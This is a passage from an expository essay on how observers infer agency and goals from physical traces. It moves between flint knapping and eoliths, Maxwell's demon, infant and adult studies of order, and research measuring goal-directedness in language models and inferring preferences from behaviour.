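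*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) comes closer to the intervention test. It gives seven language models the same task twice, such as an essay or a translation, and changes only the promised consequence of success, such as which country's lives would be saved or which policy would be adopted. Judges who can't see the promised consequence then compare the two pieces of work. If the models were working for the consequences, they should do better when success would bring about something they prefer. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behaviour. That counts against the idea that those preferences guide the work, but a model that already performs as well as it can on every task would also show no difference.

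Behaviour in familiar conditions may not reveal enough to predict what a system will do elsewhere. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well anyone could predict an agent in new surroundings from its behaviour alone, assuming it relies on an internal model of the world. If we don't know what that model contains, a sensible action can look like a mistake.

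In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations as well as the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They had it find its way to a goal square in grids of different sizes. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as we would expect if the model was responding to the task and not to a quirk of the layout.

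A useless key, however, did affect the model's route. In grids where a key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded every time. When the team removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games. If so, an observer who assumed that the model's only aim was to reach the goal square would have treated its moves towards the key as random error.

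To estimate how the model represented the grid, the team trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The network identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal near its real position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Some of these would match by chance, since an inaccurate map also has best moves, but the result suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

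The reconstructed map may still not be what guided the moves. The team altered the model's internal activity to shift the position of the goal or the model on the map. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect on the model's choices. Its choices changed only when the team altered every layer at once, at particular points in the text.

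## What the formal measures need that a single object does not supply

The tests on mice, triangles and language models began with a set of possible goals, a decision about what counted as the suspected agent, and a record of its behaviour. Someone who picks up a flint has only the flint and has to get all three from elsewhere.

### A goal for any behaviour

If any goal is allowed, every behaviour is optimal for something. The proof takes two lines:

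1. Give everything the system actually did, taken as a whole, a utility of 1, and give every other course of behaviour a utility of 0.
2. The system scored 1, and nothing else it could have done would have scored more, so its behaviour was optimal.

By this reasoning, if the goal was to produce exactly these scars in exactly this order, a knapper who produced them made no mistakes, and the same would be true of a river. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions an even simpler case. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour, because no behaviour can then be improved on.

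The goal "get a sharp edge" is much shorter to describe than a list of scars, but real makers make mistakes, and a full explanation has to describe those too. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a preference for simplicity can't separate the goals from the mistakes. They split an explanation of behaviour into a reward, which is what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and contains all the agent's biases and errors. They assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so watching for longer would not help.

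Several combinations fit any behaviour perfectly. For a knapper who mostly produces sharp flakes but sometimes produces a blunt one, they include these:

| What the knapper wants | How the knapper chooses | What a blunt flake was |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the actions taken | Always picks the best action | A success |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Neither a success nor a failure |
| Anything except the actions taken | Always picks the worst action | A failure, like every other flake |
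| Blunt flakes | Usually gets things backwards | A rare success |

A program that contains a reward and a planner needs only a few more lines to compute the behaviour, so no combination can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Adding a few lines to a description of the behaviour is also enough to produce any of the first three combinations, so these are about as simple as an explanation can be. The last one needs only a couple more minus signs than the sensible explanation, that the knapper wants sharp flakes and sometimes fails.

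Suppose 80 of a knapper's 100 flakes are sharp and 20 are blunt. If the knapper wanted sharp flakes and failed at random one time in five, describing the exact sequence of results would take about 72 bits. If the knapper wanted exactly this sequence, there would be no failures to describe, but stating the goal would take about 72 bits. If the knapper wanted blunt flakes and failed four times in five, the description would again take about 72 bits. A pattern in the blunt flakes, such as a tendency to come from flat parts of the core, would shorten all three descriptions.

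Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the strange explanations are close to the simplest possible if the programming language can express basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer. For people, it would have to include details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their concern was AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. Whatever such a system did, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some reward consistent with the people's behaviour.

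A knapper who wants nothing and follows a fixed rule is what Orseau and colleagues call a device. Simplicity alone therefore can't strongly favour an agent over a device that behaves the same way, a problem they ran into when they let devices include planners. This problem doesn't affect the evidence that a person struck the stone, such as flint from a distant source, but it does affect claims about what that person wanted.

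### What it costs to narrow the goals

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions, beyond a preference for simplicity, that they did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they include beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Two such assumptions would settle the case of the 100 flakes. The first is that makers get what they want more often than chance would produce it. If careless blows on this stone would produce blunt flakes half the time, a knapper who produces them 20% of the time is trying to avoid them, since one who wanted them would be doing worse than chance. The second is that the goal is on a short list, such as cutting, scraping and pounding, which rules out the goal of making this exact sequence of flakes.

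Both assumptions can mislead. The first needs a baseline for careless blows, and that baseline depends on the stone and the striker. An archaeologist who made the second assumption, that makers usually succeed, might conclude from the battered edges of some of the bonobos' cores that the apes had wanted to batter them.

A short list of goals can omit the real one. The capuchins of Serra da Capivara may have been breaking stones to lick the dust, and few archaeologists would have listed that goal. The calculation would not reveal the omission, because it would divide all the probability among the listed goals, however badly they fitted. One safeguard is to include a model with no goal, such as the one in the grid experiment that treated all moves as equally likely and best explained the random path.

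Knowledge of the maker helps decide what belongs on the list, but, as Sober requires, that knowledge has to come from something other than the disputed stone. There is little such knowledge for a stone more than three million years old, so the list is more of a guess.

### Where the agent stops

An observer also has to decide what to count as the agent. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues from physics that this decision determines whether there is any goal-directed behaviour to find.

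In Samengo's account, a goal-directed system reaches a small set of final states from many starting states. A football may start anywhere in a stadium and end up in the net, and its position in the net no longer shows where it started. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the final state would determine the starting state. The information about where the ball started must have moved outside the part of the world we are describing.

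Samengo's clearest example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules through in only one direction. Suppose there are 100 molecules, each equally likely to start in either chamber. It takes 100 bits to record which chamber each one is in. When they have all reached the left chamber, it takes none, and the 100 bits are in the demon's memory. If we describe only the gas, its entropy has fallen, and this decrease seems goal-directed. The total entropy is unchanged once we include the demon's memory, so there no longer seems to be a goal.

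Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw the border. *Agency in Physics* (2020) similarly describes agency as a way of talking about events that leaves out some of the physical links between them. For example, a physicist who says what happens "if we compress the gas" leaves out whatever would cause them to compress it.

Abel and colleagues extend the argument beyond the border. They start from four conditions for agency and argue that each depends on a choice, which they call part of a reference frame. A knapper illustrates all four:

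| Condition for agency | Choice the observer makes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What is inside it | Whether the hammerstone is part of the knapper |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include | Whether a teacher's instructions are part of the story |
| It has a goal | Which goals are meaningful | "A sharp edge" or "exactly these scars" |
| It adapts | Which changes count | Any change in where the blow lands, or only a change of method |

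A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues say that something besides the behaviour has to rule out such goals. They describe their argument as philosophical, without a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by examining the tests. They argue that a score like the one MacDermott and colleagues propose measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. In a maze with no cheese, for instance, wandering at random is as good a way of pursuing cheese as any other.

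The formal measures also require knowing how specific a goal is. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or relief from hunger. If there are two mice, each may base its moves on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The program did no better than chance. They take this to suggest that networks do not store goals in any standard form. But it is weak evidence against reading goals from a network's activity, because Xu and Rivera's classifier could use activity to distinguish two kinds of training.

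#### Relative or arbitrary?

These arguments show that judging whether something is an agent depends on assumptions. Abel and colleagues also call the choice of assumptions arbitrary, but that does not follow from the arguments.

Many claims that seem to conflict are answers to different questions. An archaeologist can accept both that a scraper on its own doesn't adapt to anything and that a knapper with a hammerstone and a core does. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues consider a thermostat with and without its designers.

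Once someone has stated the frame, the answer is a matter of fact. Suppose we agree to count a knapper as goal-directed if they would have struck differently when a different edge was needed. Whether a particular knapper would have done so is a fact about that knapper, so if two archaeologists who accept the definition disagree about it, one of them is wrong. Whether a hand or a falling rock struck the flint does not depend on the frame.

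Frames also differ in how well they predict. Samengo points out that if the demon didn't work on weekends, the theory that the gas wants to shrink would make wrong predictions on those days. Similarly, one journey doesn't show that a car drives itself. The car would have to reach the same place from many starting points and in different traffic. The rock's supposed goal of convincing people that it is a rock predicts nothing that physics doesn't already predict.

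Samengo's criterion is still too broad to help an archaeologist. A cup of tea cools to room temperature however hot it starts, and its entropy falls as it cools. So it has a "goal" in Samengo's sense, as does the ball in Flint's valley, but that description doesn't tell us whether a person was involved.

The comparison with physics is also limited, because no simple rule converts scores of agency from one frame to another. By contrast, two observers moving at different speeds can use a simple rule to convert between their measurements of a train's speed. If one system scores 0.5 with one set of goals and another scores 0.2 with a different set, the scores do not show which system is more of an agent.

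A frame becomes arbitrary if someone chooses it after seeing the result in order to get the answer they want. Rutot came close to this when he counted only the useful-looking stones in a bed as eoliths. Archaeologists can guard against it by choosing the boundary, the goals and the baseline before they sort the stones, and by reporting whether other reasonable choices would change the result.

They can also avoid being too specific about goals. "Somebody wanted a sharp edge" must be at least as probable as "somebody wanted a sharp edge for scraping deer hides", because the second claim includes the first. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions clearly and apply them only in suitable settings.

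### From one core to a series of choices

A finished flint is a single result, but most of the formal tests need data on many decisions, and some need experiments on the maker. Refitting can recover some of the decisions. Each step shows the core before a blow, the edges available and where the blow landed. These correspond to the observation, the options and the action in the tests that distinguish agents from devices.

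The turned cobble from Lagar Velho preserves only eight removals. If four edges were usable each time, eight decisions could score at most 16 bits on MacDermott and colleagues' measure. The two blocks from the hearth layer produced more than 200 pieces, so they could support a much more demanding test.

The record has gaps because a blow that detaches nothing leaves no flake to refit. Such a blow may crush some of the edge, but an analyst who counts only flakes will overestimate how often the knapper succeeded.

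Mistakes are especially useful because they act as unplanned experiments. A failed flake leaves a step that changes the core in a way the knapper did not choose, so we can compare what happened after steps with what happened after clean removals.

Suppose a collection has 20 steps, and later blows from another direction cleared 12 of them. If an undirected process would clear only 10% of steps this way, the chance of it clearing at least 12 is about 1 in 17 million. But a step makes it harder to remove more flakes from the old direction, so even if the blows are random, more of the successful ones may come from other directions. If the true natural rate is 40%, the chance is about 6%. The comparison therefore requires naturally battered cores that also developed steps.

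Gaps in a refitted core can also be informative, because each gap has the shape of the missing flake. Suppose ten usable flakes came off a core and two are missing. If the two were lost at random, the chance that they were the two with the longest cutting edges is 1 in 45. Running water would tend to remove the smallest flakes first. If sharp flakes were missing from many cores, that would suggest that somebody wanted them. The macaques' nut-cracking sites do not show this pattern.

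#### Replication in place of intervention

Researchers can ask a modern knapper for a blunt edge and see what changes, but they can't do this with an ancient one. If they change the requested edge and keep the stone and hammer the same, any mark that also changes carries information about the goal. A bulb of percussion might stay the same, in which case it carries information only about the blow.

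This method tests a substitute in place of the ancient maker. The results apply to the maker only to the extent that it would have responded in the same way. That assumption is easier to defend for a modern human at Lagar Velho than for an unknown species at Lomekwi.

Researchers can also experiment on a copy of the object. *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) describes a roughly 40,000-year-old vulture's wing bone from a German cave, with a V-shaped notch at one end and evenly rounded holes. When someone blew into an accurate replica and covered different holes, it produced recognisable notes, which suggested that the bone was a flute.

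The replica shows that the bone could work as a flute. To find out how strongly this supports the idea that someone made it as one, researchers would also have to test replicas with the holes in other places and bones that animals had pierced. If nearly any hollow bone with holes plays recognisable notes, the replica adds little evidence. If moving the holes slightly ruins the notes, their positions are much harder to explain without a maker who cared about the sound.

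### Reading people from crumbs

Most people infer what others did from the traces they leave without doing any of these calculations. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) tested how systematic these inferences are. Forty adults saw 23 plans of a room, each a seven-by-seven grid with three possible destinations, up to three doors and, in some cases, inner walls. Each plan included a small pile of cookie crumbs left by somebody passing through. The participants judged where that person was going and, if there were several doors, which one they had used.

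The researchers compared these judgments with a model that adds up the possible paths:

**P(crumbs | door, goal) = sum over all paths of P(path | door, goal) × P(crumbs | path)**

In the model, people take efficient routes and are equally likely to drop the crumbs anywhere along the way. Suppose there are two shortest routes to goal A, each eight squares long, and both pass through the crumbs. The probability of the crumbs is then 1/8. If there are four shortest routes to goal B, each ten squares long, and only one passes through the crumbs, the probability is 1/4 × 1/10, or 1/40, so the crumbs favour goal A by 5 to 1.

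| Experiment | Participants | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal and the door | 40 | 0.94 |
| The same, after seeing a record of nine earlier visits | 160 | 0.91 |
| Judge from two piles whether one or two people were there | 40 | 0.76 |

A simpler model based on features such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal had a correlation of only 0.49 in the first experiment. In a later experiment, another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in these drawings had a correlation of 0.89 with the first group's judgments, which supports the idea that people work out what happened by imagining the route.

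The correlations are between average judgments and the model, so they do not show that each participant reasoned this well. They also do not measure accuracy, because nobody had walked through the rooms and there was no true answer to check against.

The participants also knew far more than an archaeologist does. The researchers told them that somebody had been there, that there were only three possible goals, and that the person had gone straight to one of them. Lopez-Brau and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave open how people decide that an agent was present.

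### Order, babies and a musical staircase

People seem to connect order with agents from an early age. The psychologist George Newman told Yale Scientific that someone who sees a neat stack of rocks automatically assumes somebody stacked them. In 2010, he and his colleagues tested whether infants make a similar connection. The blog post *making messes brings babies closer to* (2014) describes the experiments.

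Infants aged 7 and 12 months watched videos in which a ball moved towards some blocks behind a screen. When the screen came down, the blocks were either tidier or messier. In one version the ball had eyes and seemed to move by itself, and in the other it was an ordinary rolling ball. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect. The 12-month-olds looked longer when the ordinary ball had apparently tidied the blocks, but they looked equally long at both results when the ball seemed alive. The 7-month-olds showed no clear pattern. A second experiment compared a hand with a claw, and the infants seemed to expect the claw, like the ordinary ball, to make a mess.

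Lili Ma and Fei Xu found a similar response in nine-month-olds, according to The American Scholar's *On Expecting Things to Fall Apart*. The infants saw red and yellow balls in either a regular or a random order, then saw the hand or claw responsible. They looked longer at the claw than at the hand, but only when the order was regular.

The 12-month-olds' responses resemble a comparison of likelihoods. Agents make things both tidy and messy, whereas rolling balls rarely tidy anything, so order is evidence of an agent. But infants also see people tidying up every day, and might instead have learned to associate people with order. That association would mislead them whenever something else produced the order.

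Schachner and Kim (2018), in *Entropy, order and agency*, separated these explanations in adults. Sixty people saw an animated staircase in which each step played a musical note. A curtain then covered it, and they heard five notes. They rated whether a ball had rolled down the stairs or a cartoon character called Fred had been there, from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred).

On one staircase, a rolling ball would play a descending scale. On the other, the steps were out of order, so a rolling ball would play a jumble. The average ratings were:

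| Notes heard | Steps in order | Steps out of order |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | 1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | 1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | 0.82 | 0.87 |

The adults attributed the same descending scale to the ball on one staircase and to Fred on the other. They attributed jumbled notes to Fred when a rolling ball could not have produced them. The ascending scale was orderly, and a ball could not have produced it on either staircase, but it did not suggest Fred any more strongly than the jumbled notes did on the ordered staircase. The adults were judging whether the ball could have produced the notes, and order alone did not strengthen the inference to Fred.

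That is the right way to reason, but the participants knew how the staircase worked. Schachner and Kim had excluded 24 other people who failed questions about which steps played the highest and lowest notes. Nobody had shown Harrison or Prestwich what underground pressure could do to a flint, so they would have gone wrong even if they had reasoned as well as these participants.

*Detecting the involvement of agents through physical reasoning* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people detect agents by using intuitive physics to judge how likely a scene is to arise naturally. This intuition comes from ordinary experience of things falling, rolling and toppling, so it is a good guide to a stack of rocks in a wood, but a poor one to what happens when a glacier drags stones across flint or elephants cross the same gravel for thousands of years.

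Imperfections also make objects look human-made. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner report that people find block towers with small, humanlike errors faster than they find perfectly aligned ones, and tend to think that overly perfect objects came from a factory. An uneven edge is a reasonable sign that a person made something instead of a machine, but it doesn't help distinguish a person's work from a river's, because rivers also leave uneven edges.

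The impression that a person arranged something can work well at home but also fail in a gravel pit, where people make far fewer of the arrangements. Suppose we get this impression from 90% of the arrangements that people made and 5% of those that nature made. It would be right more than 99% of the time in a house where people made nine out of ten arrangements, but only about 2% of the time in a gravel pit where they made one in 1,000.

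At home, we can also ask who moved the books and find out when we were wrong. Harrison collected eoliths for decades without that kind of correction, so he became quicker at recognising them with practice but could not learn from it whether anyone had made them.
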